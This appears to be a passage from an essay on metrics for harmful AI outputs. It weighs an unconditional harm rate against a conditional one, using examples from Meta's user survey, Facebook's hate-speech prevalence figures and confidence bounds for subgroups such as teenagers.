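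A score that includes frequency but not severity can rank serious problems below minor ones, as it did in Meta's survey. The researchers multiplied the share of users who had experienced each issue by how often it happened to them. Of the 22 issues, too many ads ranked first, ahead of unwanted sexual advances and content about self-harm. Impersonation ranked last, yet the people it affected were the most likely to take action afterwards and to say it had discouraged them from posting.

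### The case for the unconditional rate

Most of these objections also apply to the conditional rate, h. It does not show how many harmful outputs a model produces, how serious they are or which users receive them. If a policy omits a harm, neither rate counts it. However, growth in benign traffic can lower u but not h.

An unconditional rate falls when total use grows and the number of harmful outputs stays the same, which is sometimes a reasonable property. Road deaths per kilometre driven also fall if people drive ten times as far and the number of deaths doesn't change. The lower rate reflects the extra useful travel. In the same way, a service that produces 200 harmful outputs among 10 million responses gives its users more benefit for the same harm than one that produces 200 among 1 million.

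The main argument for u is that it reflects what users receive. Facebook defends prevalence in similar terms and notes that some posts stay online unviewed for a long time. In *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, the Online Hate Prevention Institute points out that Facebook cut its removals of hate speech by 79% with little or no effect on prevalence, and says this should not be possible. It would be possible if few people would have seen the posts that Facebook stopped removing, an explanation the institute itself mentions. The published figures alone are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

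Developers can reveal much of what u hides by publishing other figures beside it. In the growth example, "2 per 100,000, or 200 a day" would show that the number of harmful outputs had not fallen. Separate rates for minor and serious outputs would let readers decide how much weight to give each.

Measuring rates for particular groups would show some kinds of concentration in harmful outputs, but it requires larger samples. If teenagers receive 5% of a model's responses, a random sample of 100,000 contains about 5,000 of theirs. Finding no harmful outputs among those 5,000 would give an upper 95% bound of 0.06%, compared with 0.003% if there were none in the whole sample. A developer can get a tighter bound for teenagers by sampling more of their conversations, if it knows which users are teenagers.

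Even a separate rate for each group may hide differences between groups if it combines several harms. In Meta's survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the previous week, compared with 14.6% of boys. But boys were more likely to report being bullied (14.4%, compared with 8.6% of girls).
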